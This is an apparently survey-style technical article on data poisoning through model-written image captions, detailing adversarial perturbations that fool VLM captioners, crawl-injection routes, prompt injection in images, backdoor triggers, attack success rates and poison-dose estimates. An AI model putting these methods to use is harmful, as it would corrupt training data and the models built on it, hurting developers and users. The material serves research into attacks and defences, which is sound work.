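# Poisoning model-written captions and labels to corrupt the models trained on them

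## How models came to caption the data that trains other models

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Models that generate or interpret images learn mostly from images paired with text descriptions. Since about 2023, vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, have written a growing share of those descriptions. A captioner is a VLM used to describe images for a training set. Its captions are one kind of synthetic annotation, which is any caption, label, score or preference that a model produces and developers use as training data. A successor model is any model trained on another model's annotations or outputs, even if the two belong to different families. An attacker who misleads or takes control of a captioner can corrupt its successors without tampering with them directly.

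### From alt-text to recaptioning

Captions for training images used to come from the web. Web authors can attach a short description, called alt-text, to an image. Screen readers speak it aloud, and browsers show it when the image fails to load. Crawlers gathered billions of these descriptions. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) names LAION-5B and similar collections as the training data for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, two early image generators.

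Alt-text is poor training data because people write it for other purposes. A shop may fill it with a product code, or a newspaper with the photographer's name. According to the same survey, such text is short and noisy, focuses on context and rarely lists the attributes or positions of objects. *VCap* (2026) adds that it leaves out many of the facts in the picture. *MONET* (2026), a paper on an open image dataset, compares original web captions with those of four VLMs and finds the web captions often unreliable. Some miss the content of the image entirely or describe something unrelated. The paper bases this finding on selected examples and gives no error rate, but nobody in the field seems to dispute it.

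Recaptioning replaces this text. A script passes each image to a VLM with a fixed prompt and stores the description it returns beside the image. The successor model later trains on the pair. The prompt can be very simple. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) uses a two-sentence prompt that asks for a detailed description and forbids mention of anything absent from the picture. Its captioner was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small, publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

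Microsoft's report on its image generator, *Lens* (2026), describes a training set of 800 million images, all captioned by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at an average of 109 words each. The team also trained three identical small generators on the same 130 million images, one with brief captions ("a photo of a cat"), one with detailed captions and one with an even mixture. The detailed captions gave the best score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. This is evidence that detail helps, but it doesn't directly compare a model's captions with the web's, because GPT-4.1 wrote the brief captions too. However, a web crawl won't supply accurate 109-word captions for every image.

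Captioning with a model is also cheap. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) captioned all of *GPIC*, a public dataset of just over 100 million images, in about 1,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. They ruled out closed models as too expensive and chose Qwen3-VL-4B, which ran much faster than the largest model they tried and scored almost as well for overall caption quality (1.68 out of 2, against 1.73). The same model also filtered out blurred, blank and unsafe images.

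### Who captions for whom

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, reviewed the documentation of 13 image generators released between 2022 and late 2024. For three of them (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX), they found no concrete information about training data or captions. Nine of the other ten openly used images from the internet. In 2023, the developers of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 were the first to report that VLM captions markedly improved their model, and every documented generator in the survey after it used them. OpenAI and Google captioned with in-house models. The rest used public ones, so an attacker can download the same weights and experiment on them in private (white-box access).

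Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the same practice. *Visual Generation in the New Era* concludes that the industry "has standardized" on VLM captions, and Qwen captioners recur in its examples. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rewrote the captions of 200 million images for a generator called X-Omni, and Qwen3-VL-8B writes four kinds of caption for JoyAI-Image. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba trained its own generator on the output of a Qwen captioner, which produces a description and a structured record of style, watermarks and visible text in a single pass. What *Visual Generation in the New Era* says about the newest closed image systems from Google and OpenAI is guesswork, because the two companies publish almost nothing on how they build them.

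Model-written captions are used to train VLMs as well as image generators. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM trained partly on captions from several other VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its developers used CLIP, an image-text matching model, to score how well web captions fit their images. They kept the high-scoring captions and recaptioned the images whose captions scored low. *Mage-VL* (2026) describes another VLM trained on recaptioned images. An agent built on GPT-5 graded sample captions to help the developers improve the captioning prompt. VLMs like these can then caption images for training later models.

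Captions are the bulk of synthetic annotation but by no means all of it:

- **Scores.** When the Lens team tuned their generator by reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 wrote the grading criteria and GPT-4.1-mini graded the pictures: 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every one of 180 steps, or roughly 200,000 images.
- **Preferences.** The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate reward models, which stand in for human preferences, for beauty, fit to the prompt and portrait quality. People still do some of this work by hand. Experts labelled over 200,000 preference pairs for EditReward, a project on judging image edits.
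- **Segmentation.** Masks that mark which pixels belong to which object now often come from a model, as they do in the editing data for FireRed-Image-Edit.
- **Deliberately false captions.** In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), a VLM writes five correct captions for an image and five that are wrong in some visible detail, as counter-examples for a system that matches text to pictures.

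Captioning errors pass down these pipelines even without an attacker. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026), a report from Adobe, describes captioners that invent details and misjudge how objects relate, and argues that the mismatched pairs degrade the generators trained on them. The developers of Z-Image, a compact Chinese generator, refuse to train on the outputs of proprietary models because errors might accumulate in a closed loop. Both concerns are about unintended errors that lower quality, whereas an attacker would want to choose the error.

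### A statue captioned "cat"

Poison can affect a model all the time or only when the input contains a particular feature. In the second case, the attacker plants a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour the model learns in training. The feature that activates it is called the trigger, and might be an odd phrase in a prompt or a small mark in the corner of a picture.

Wu and colleagues use an example to show how recaptioning affected older kinds of attack. Suppose someone wants an image generator to draw statues whenever a user asks for a cat. The simplest method is dirty-label poison, which pairs an image with a wrong caption. The attacker posts photographs of statues with the alt-text "cat" and waits for a crawler to collect them. A pipeline that stores alt-text adds the false pairs to its training set. But if the pipeline has a captioner, the VLM writes a new caption from the pixels, such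 as "a marble statue in a garden", and the script replaces the false alt-text with it.

Clean-label poison can survive recaptioning. The attacker subtly alters a photograph of a cat so that it carries features of a statue that people hardly notice. The caption "cat" is still correct, so the captioner will write it again. Nightshade, a well-known attack on image generators, works this way. But, as Wu and colleagues point out, the attacker must compute the alteration against the model that will train on the image, and poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on another.

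But an attacker can also target the captioner. If an attacker alters the statue photograph so that the VLM itself writes "cat", the training set again holds a statue captioned "cat", the kind of pair that recaptioning was supposed to remove. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model later trained on the captions. When millions of unconnected people wrote the captions as alt-text, an attacker had to plant false ones page by page, whereas a weakness in a single captioner repeats across every image that exploits it and every dataset the captioner helped to build. Wu and colleagues consider it impractical to verify millions of captions, which seems right for checking every one, though a developer could read a sample.

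Captioners also overwrite web captions less completely than the example suggests. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores web captions by how well they fit the image. It keeps captions that score above 0.65 and replaces those below 0.30 with new ones the captioner writes from the image. For scores in between, the captioner also receives the web caption as context, so that names and specific entities carry over into the new text. The caption "cat" under a statue would presumably score badly and be replaced, but a caption that correctly describes the statue and misidentifies whom it portrays might well survive. In the middle band, an outsider's words go directly into the captioner's input.

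Other developers also keep web text in the mixture. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Qwen-Image trains on raw alt-text alongside the new captions, and original captions make up about 55% of FireRed-Image-Edit's pre-training mix, falling to 10% by the fine-tuning stage. Some pipelines add facts that aren't visible in the picture. Qwen-Image-2.0 has "knowledge captions" with background information, and the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), from Tencent, describes two helper agents that read the text in an image and name the entities in it. The developers then check the finished caption against what the agents found. This would catch some of the captioner's mistakes, but the agents look at the same image, which may have been doctored.

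### Getting into the crawl

To poison a dataset, an outsider must be able to place material where its builder will pick it up. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed one way to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it and it expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers found that 0.71% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the dataset cost no more than $60 a year. They bought a few domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

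The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of the dataset. They chose captions whose images they could have bought for $1,000 in total, swapped in 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of the dataset), and trained an image-text matching model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as obscene, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure comes from ten target labels and one model architecture, so the exact number deserves little weight, and the more important result is that so few images had any effect.

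The attacker in this scenario controls the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the published list. The attack therefore relied on finding captions that already contained the right word and putting the wrong picture at their addresses. Recaptioning the images with a model would defeat this, because the model would describe whatever picture is now at the address. But the attacker could still replace the images, and one who can fool the captioning model no longer needs a suitable caption on the list.

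Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the method and found none. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted their remedy, a cryptographic fingerprint for each image that reveals any later change. A fingerprint doesn't protect against an image that was already malicious when the crawler first collected it, and posting such an image takes little skill. GPIC draws on Flickr and Wikimedia, where the public uploads images, and kept 101.3 million of the 110.6 million images collected, about 92%, after filtering and removing duplicates. Other developers filter far more strictly. HunyuanImage 3.0 kept under 45% of its raw pool, and FireRed-Image-Edit kept about 6%. These rates are for images in general, and the reports do not measure how many planted images survive filtering.

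For web text there is a measurement. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in the training data of a language model. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of passing each stage. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then put poisoned comments into stored copies of such pages. The software that extracts text from a page captured 71.9% of them. Three filters in a row (general rules, English, quality) passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, or 5.5% overall. Hence

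$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13% of pages. That sounds negligible until one compares it with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training corpus whose filters they used. Earlier research had found 250 poisoned documents enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and at this rate an attacker would have to try somewhat under 200,000 pages to land that many, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements, the other route they examined, failed because their content never appears in the plain text that crawlers save.

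Poison that enters a model's training data can lose most of its effect in later training. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on text that was 0.1% poison, favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction tuning, the gap shrank to 2.6 points.

The 0.13% figure does not carry over to pictures. Graf and colleagues tested web text for language models, with one set of filters and no live posting, and a test for English prose does not apply to photographs. One side experiment comes closer to captioning. A language model rewrote the poisoned passages, as developers now do to produce synthetic training text. The rewriting removed poison made of strange strings and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims in natural prose survived. This suggests that a model in the middle of a pipeline removes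 some poison but is much less effective against poison that looks like ordinary content.

### Four entry points

Poison can enter a captioning pipeline through the image, an instruction inside the image, the captioner's weights, or statistical traces in the captions.

An attacker who can only get pictures into a crawl can corrupt their captions in two ways. An adversarial perturbation, a small computed change that people hardly notice, can make the captioner describe something that isn't there. A picture can also carry a prompt injection, which is text or a signal that the captioner follows as an instruction instead of describing. Captioning pipelines are already designed to read text in images. Lens and Qwen-Image, for example, both copy visible text verbatim into the caption so that the image generator learns to spell.

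Tampering with a captioner's weights requires a different kind of access. An attacker who trains or modifies the captioner before a dataset builder downloads it can add a backdoor that leaves its captions normal until a trigger appears. With statistical traces, every caption may be true. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data with no visible link to that trait, and a reviewer who compared each caption with its picture would find nothing wrong.

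## Images altered so that a captioner describes the wrong thing

Wu and colleagues use the name "adversarial mislabelling" for the attack that gets a statue captioned "cat". Its first stage makes small computed changes to pictures, a technique researchers have used to fool image classifiers for more than a decade.

### Matching features

A typical VLM has two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers, its features, and a language model writes text from those features. Pictures of similar things get similar features, so two cats lie close together and a cat lies far from a statue. The attack moves a statue picture across that gap while hardly changing how it looks to people:

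$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\ \phi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |\delta|<\epsilon$$

Here $x_r$ is a photograph of a statue (the reference image) and $x_t$ is a photograph of a cat (the target image). The perturbation $\delta$ is a grid of small numbers, one for each colour value in the statue photograph, and $x_r+\delta$ is the altered photograph that the attacker posts online. The function $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder, so $\phi(x_t)$ gives the features of the cat photograph. Dist measures how far apart two sets of features are.

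The attacker starts from the unaltered statue and adjusts $\delta$ step by step to shrink the distance. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. In the main experiments it was 16/255, so a colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale could move by at most 16, about 6% of the range. The cat photograph is only a template and never needs to go online.

Wu and colleagues took the algorithm, whose formula involves no text, from an earlier method, AttackVLM. They preferred it to methods that push an image towards a written caption, because matching one image to another misled captioners more strongly. It also produces better captions. The attack leaves the language model alone and changes only what the encoder passes to it. If the altered statue has nearly the same features as a real photograph of a tabby on a sofa, the language model will describe the tabby as it would for the real photograph,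 in a complete sentence that probably mentions the sofa. In the experiments, captions of altered images averaged about 120 characters, much like captions of ordinary ones. A filter that discards vague or garbled captions would therefore catch few of them.

### When the attacker has the captioner's weights

Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA, BLIP-3 (also known as xGen-MM) and CogVLM, three open captioners that developers had used to prepare data for image generators. The pictures came from LAION Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket, two collections of over 500,000 images each. They drew 25 random pairs of subjects from the 100 most common in each collection, and used only photographs that CLIP matched to their subject with confidence above 0.99. This excludes ambiguous pictures and probably raises the success rate, but a real attacker can choose clear pictures too.

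An altered statue counted as mislabelled only if its caption contained "cat", did not contain "statue", and had a higher CLIP similarity to the cat photograph than to the statue photograph. By this fairly strict standard, the mislabelling rate averaged 72% on LAION Aesthetics and 91% on Photo-Concept-Bucket. The three captioners' rates differed by at most four percentage points within each collection. Wu and colleagues suspect the rate was lower on LAION Aesthetics because many of its pictures show a single object on a white background, which leaves less detail in which to hide a change.

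The successes were seldom borderline. To measure how completely the false caption replaced the true one, the researchers computed

$$\frac{\text{sim}\big(x_t,\ \text{caption of } x_r+\delta\big)}{\text{sim}\big(x_t,\ \text{caption of } x_t\big)}$$

where sim is CLIP similarity. A value of 1 means that the altered statue's caption fits the cat photograph as well as the cat's own caption does. The averages ran from 0.90 to 0.97. The matching ratio for the statue, which shows how much of the true content survives in the caption, was between 0.04 and 0.06.

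The choice of prompt made little difference. Wu and colleagues gave CogVLM five prompts, ranging from a request for as few words as possible to one for the most detailed caption, and the first ratio stayed between 0.94 and 0.98. A prompt telling the model to avoid speculation and describe only what was visible did no better than the rest. However, this comparison covers only how close the false captions came to the target. The researchers don't give a mislabelling rate for each prompt, so the prompt could still have had a modest effect on that rate.

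The size of the permitted change mattered more. For CogVLM they tried five limits from 2/255 to 32/255, with 200 images at each. The attack began to work at around 4/255 and reached 91% at 16/255, and raising the limit to 32/255 added little. Captions were also less exact at 2/255, where the first ratio fell to 0.6.

Wu and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, which slightly overstates the case at 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people 50 images, half of them altered by a newer attack under the same limit, and asked which ones had been tampered with. The participants picked out 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they picked out 27% of the altered images. They knew that half the images might be altered and had only 50 to check, so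 someone skimming a sample from a dataset of millions would surely find fewer.

### When the attacker has no access

All of these results assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the captioner's weights. Without those weights, the plain attack's mislabelling rate was under 1%. The perturbation exploits peculiarities of one encoder, and an encoder trained differently still represents the altered image of a statue as a statue.

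The remedy is to match the cat's features in several encoders at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{k}\ \text{Dist}\big(\phi_k(x_r+\delta),\ \phi_k(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |\delta|<\epsilon$$

The index $k$ covers eight publicly available encoders, and $\mathbb{E}_k$ is their average. A change that works on all eight is more likely to rely on something encoders have in common, so it is also more likely to work on an encoder outside the set. With the limit still at 16/255, the mislabelling rate rose to 73% on LLaVA and 81% on BLIP-3, but only to 19% on CogVLM. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure to CogVLM's encoder, which they think differs more from the eight they used.

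The researchers then sent the images to two commercial captioning services. Microsoft's Azure AI mislabelled 42% of them and Google's Vertex AI 45%. These rates come from the four pairs of subjects that had worked best in the earlier tests, so the rates for an arbitrary pair would probably be lower. Google's false captions matched the target less closely than Microsoft's (a ratio of 0.58, against 0.67).

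The paper's abstract reports "high attack success (over 73%)" against the commercial captioners. This figure is the poison success rate on the successor model, though it could easily be mistaken for the mislabelling rate. It was measured after the attacker had tested the images on each service and kept only those that worked. The poison success rate was 73% with Google's captions and 82% with Microsoft's.

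An attacker can reasonably keep only the images that work, since anyone can pay to test them on these services. Microsoft charged $0.60 for 1,000 captions and Google $1.50, and the researchers needed about five queries per image. At a 42% success rate, an attacker who wanted 125 working images would need to make about 300 and spend roughly $0.90 testing them with Microsoft. But the attacker has to know which service the dataset builder uses. An attacker who can't query the builder's captioner has to post the images without testing them, and every image that fails enters the dataset with a correct caption.

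### Captioners released in 2025 and 2026

The three open captioners in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Several teams have since tested newer captioners, nearly always with black-box attacks. They confirmed that plain feature matching hardly transfers and found a way to make it transfer better.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined why attacks fail and found that the failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image, with no recognisable detail. The attacked models often detected something odd but did not identify it as the target, and gave vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract". For one earlier method, 13% of GPT-4o's responses to failed attacks were vague, compared with 76% of Gemini 2.0's. A dataset builder might discard such captions, but they would not train a later model to label statues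 as cats.

In that paper, comparing the whole altered picture with the whole target gave the closest match on the attacker's own encoders but the lowest success on other models. Li and colleagues instead matched a different random portion of the picture at each step, again using several encoders. Each portion has to resemble the target by itself, so the perturbation acquires local details that other encoders also respond to. Their method, M-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that successive portions pulled the optimisation in nearly unrelated directions, so they averaged over several portions at each step to make it more stable.

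The table gives success rates for recent models at 16/255, with 100 pairs of images in each test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the original M-Attack in *DarkLLM* to compare it with their own method, and Zhao and colleagues ran their improved version of M-Attack. The figure for plain matching is the best of three AttackVLM variants.

| Captioner | Plain feature matching | M-Attack or its successor | Tested by |
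|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4% | 87% | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 89% | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 3% | 63% | Sun and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 69% | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 61% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 95% | Zhao and colleagues |
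| Grok 4.7 | 5% | 98% | Zhao and colleagues |

The first two rows matter most for training data because GPT-4.1 wrote the captions for Lens and Qwen3-VL-8B writes them for JoyAI-Image. Both captioning models are easier to attack than OpenAI's newest models.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' mislabelling rates, because Zhao and colleagues used a looser standard. A language model scored how well each response matched the target picture in meaning, and a score of only 0.3 was enough to pass. A response could pass while still describing the altered image's true subject. A second measure used a few keywords that people had chosen for each target picture. GPT-6 Astra's responses contained at least half of the keywords in 50% of cases and all of them in 20%, compared with 88% and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A partial match can be enough for an attacker who only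 needs the word "cat" in the caption, but "a statue of a cat" would pass this test and be nearly useless as poison.

The figures are also approximate. Zhao and colleagues report success rates from 58% to 76% across several runs on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, at the same limit. On 1,000 pairs, the rates were somewhat lower than in the table, at 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tighter limits lowered the success rate more on some models than on others. At 4/255, the attack still worked 57% of the time on Grok 4.7 but only 13% of the time on GPT-6 Astra.

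Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. The improved attack succeeded on all the test images with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, but OpenAI's models have become more resistant since. Anthropic's models seem to have become easier to fool, with the success rate rising from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, though different models judged the older and newer results. More reasoning doesn't help much either, since attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at least 96% of the time at every reasoning setting. OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area, described it as uncertain, and then described the attacker's target anyway.

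None of these three teams trained a successor on the false captions.

### One pattern for any image

So far the attacker has had to compute a separate perturbation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on any image. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, computed such patterns for BLIP, a captioner from 2022. The objective is

$$\underset{\delta,\,M}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \mathcal{L}_{LM}\big(f(x+\delta\odot M),\ c_{target}\big)$$

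Here $f$ is the whole captioner and $c_{target}$ is the caption the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is low when the captioner is likely to write that caption. The mask $M$ confines the pattern $\delta$ to a few small squares of the picture. The sum runs over a small set $\mathcal{X}$ of sample photographs, so one pattern has to work on all of them. Unlike feature matching, this method directly targets the words of the caption. It also needs the captioner's weights.

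Parekh built each pattern from 20 photographs and tested it on 50 others. Changing seven squares of 16 by 16 pixels, about 1.2% of the picture, produced the chosen word in 94% to 96% of captions on average. These averages covered harmless words, offensive words and slang that a keyword filter might miss. With three squares, the averages fell to 46% to 61%.

Every altered image has a handful of noisy blocks in the same places, because the paper puts no tight limit on how far the pixels inside the squares may change. A person could spot the blocks, and so could a simple program that compared images, although the paper presents the small area as a way of keeping the change hard to see. The captions are also less useful to a poisoner than those from feature matching. The target sentences all had the form "a picture of a [word]", and in one example the captioner only added "with a bottle" to a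 description of a person on a motorcycle. Parekh did not test any captioner newer than BLIP.

Sun and colleagues propose a method that is more relevant to current pipelines. They trained a small language model to read a description of the desired caption and produce a matching perturbation. The perturbation depends on the description, not the photograph, so the attacker can add it to any image. It changes each pixel value by at most 16/255, and the attacker needs no access to the captioner. The larger of two versions succeeded on 65% of images with Qwen3-VL-8B, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 61% with Gemini 3 Flash.

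This convenience makes the attack somewhat less precise. On GPT-4.1, the responses had an average similarity of 0.27 to the intended description, against 0.51 for M-Attack, which works on each image separately. Universal patterns may also work less well on the newest models. AnyAttack, an earlier universal method, worked on 53% of images with GPT-5-mini in Sun and colleagues' tests, but Zhao and colleagues measured only 28% on GPT-6 Astra and 19% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

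### Microsoft's reply

Wu and colleagues disclosed their attack to researchers at Microsoft and Google and sent sample images. Microsoft acknowledged the message and later replied that it judged the work to have no security impact. The paper paraphrases this reply, gives no reasons for Microsoft's judgment and mentions no assessment from Google.

There is a case for Microsoft's view. The attack makes the captioning service return a wrong caption for a picture the attacker supplied, and captioners often make mistakes anyway. It doesn't break into the service, expose other customers' data or change the model. Harm follows only if someone else collects the picture, captions it with the same service and trains on the result without catching the error.

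People buy captions to train models on, and researchers showed that captions from Microsoft's captioning service could corrupt an image generator. Unlike ordinary captioning errors, the errors an attacker causes can all concern one subject. Microsoft is also at risk as a user of model-written captions, because its image generator, Lens, was trained on captions from a model that M-Attack can fool. Nobody has shown that altered images reached Lens's training data.

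Altered images may become common even without criminals. Wu and colleagues have published code for their white-box attacks and plan a version called Hemlock, which artists could use to deter companies from training on their work without consent. If many artists adopt it, dataset builders will collect mislabelled pictures when they crawl the web.

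## What wrong captions do to the model trained on them

An image generator learns what a word looks like from the pictures whose captions contain it. Most current generators use diffusion. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The loss measures how far off the prediction is, and each training step adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. When a picture of a statue has the caption "cat", the step pushes the model towards drawing statues for the word "cat", while correctly captioned photographs of cats push it back. The outcome therefore depends on how many false and how many correct picture-caption pairs the model is trained on for that word, and even millions of photographs of other things, such as bridges, make little difference.

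### Why a few hundred pairs can be enough

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) measured how thinly training data covers each concept by counting nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which has about 600 million images. The word "dog" accounted for 0.1% of the data, and more than 92% of nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. A model also learns about dogs from images captioned "puppy", and counting such related words raises the share for "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%, but the share for "alien" only from 0.0087% to 0.012%.

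The researchers then tried plain dirty-label poison. They trained a generator from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each targeted concept. With 500 mismatched pairs, 77% of the outputs for the concept failed to show it, and with 1,000 pairs, 92% did. The researchers also updated three pretrained generators, which had already seen an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept, on 100,000 new pairs. In these models, 750 mismatched pairs spoiled about 85% of the outputs.

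Over 400 times as much clean data barely raised the dose of poison needed, probably because the poison competed only with the clean examples in the new data during the update. The model had seen most of its clean examples in earlier training. Given how often "dog" appears, 100,000 new pairs would include about 100 dogs.

Nightshade, the optimised clean-label version, needs fewer pictures. About 50 per concept gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

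### From false captions to wrong pictures

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of false captions, written by captioning models that had been deceived, on four image generators. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX on 12,500 image-caption pairs each, including 125 mislabelled images for each of 25 concepts. They trained the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 mislabelled images per concept. They ran the training from scratch only once, and it took ten days on one processor.

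They then prompted each generator for the targeted concepts, made ten pictures per concept, and used CLIP to classify each picture as one of 100 concepts. The poison success rate is the share of pictures that CLIP assigned to a concept other than the one in the prompt. It was 9% for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on the unaltered pictures with wrong captions made by hand.

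| Successor model | Training | Captions from a deceived captioner | Wrong captions made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | fine-tuned | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | fine-tuned | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | fine-tuned | 99% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | from scratch | 97% | – |

The same images poisoned all three fine-tuned models, although FLUX has a different architecture from the other two. This supports the claim that the attacker needn't know which generator will train on the captions.

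Wu and colleagues also argue that their poison is stronger than hand-made dirty labels. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, its rates were higher for every combination of dataset and captioner, at 88% to 98% against 83% to 92%. They suggest that the altered pictures are harder for the generator to fit, so each one causes a larger loss and changes the weights more. The altered pairs did have a higher loss on that model. However, the advantage nearly disappears on SDXL and reverses on FLUX. Each figure in the table rests on about 250 pictures, so a difference of one percentage point means two or three pictures. Hand-made labels also leave almost no room for improvement on SDXL and FLUX, so the claim of greater strength remains open for those two models.

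The metric counts any failure to show the concept as a success, so in an attack on "cat", a blurred shape or a dog would count just as a statue would. Wu and colleagues observed that the poisoned SDXL often drew exactly what the attacker wanted, but they give no rate. The 94% is therefore the success rate for an artist who only wants to spoil a model trained without permission, and an upper limit for an attacker who wants statues.

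The metric also misses some damage. Shan and colleagues found that a classifier accepted pictures such as a six-legged dog as correct. Human raters considered only 40% of the accepted pictures usable after 25 Nightshade images per concept, and 20% after 50.

### How many images an attacker would need

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 again with smaller doses of poisoned data. The last column of the table shows a calculation for an attacker who cannot check which images fool the captioner.

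| Mislabelled images per concept | Poison success rate | Images needed at a 45% mislabelling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0 |
| 25 | 58% | about 56 |
| 50 | 82% | about 111 |
| 75 | 87% | about 167 |
| 100 | 89% | about 222 |
| 125 | 95% | about 278 |

Most of the effect comes from the first 50 images. The researchers trained only on images the captioner had already mislabelled. Google's captioning service mislabelled 45% of the altered images, so an attacker who didn't preselect images would need about 278 (125 ÷ 0.45) to get 125 false captions. The other 153 would enter the dataset as correctly described statues and would not change the meaning of "cat". CogVLM mislabelled 19% when the attacker had no access to its weights, so the attacker would need about 660 images.

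Filtering further increases the number of pictures an attacker must plant. If planted pictures survived at the same rate as others, the attacker would need more than 600 instead of 278 for a pipeline like HunyuanImage 3.0's, which keeps under 45% of its raw images, and roughly 4,600 for FireRed-Image-Edit's, which keeps about 6%. One person could still post that many with a script.

A more serious reservation is that the training sets were small. With 25 concepts under attack at once, poison made up 3,125 of the 12,500 fine-tuning pairs, a quarter of the total. Few attackers could supply that much of a developer's data. If the clean pairs were spread evenly over the 100 concepts that CLIP could choose from, each attacked concept would have about 94 correct examples and 125 false ones. The from-scratch run is more realistic, with 2.5% poison. If its clean pairs were also spread evenly, 500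 false examples per concept outweighed nearly 4,900 correct ones. But its 500,000 pairs are still less than 0.1% of the 800 million images used to train Microsoft's Lens.

In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number of Nightshade images needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the clean data related to the concept, at about 2% of it. At that rate, an attack on a model trained from scratch on 600 million pairs would need about 1,400 images for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and almost 400,000 for "portrait". These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiment and are for optimised poison, so an attack using ordinary mismatched pairs would probably need more. Model-written captions may raise the numbers further, because a 109-word description names many more things than a line of alt-text, so fewer concepts are rare in the training data.

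An attacker would therefore do better to target rare subjects, or a developer who regularly updates a finished model on new images from the web.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The best-known result on poison doses seems to contradict this proportional rule. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents taught a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

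Earlier studies had measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that 0.1% was enough for several kinds of attack and 0.001% was enough to make a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the number of poisoned examples is a better measure than their share, at least for simple backdoors. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples determined the outcome even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

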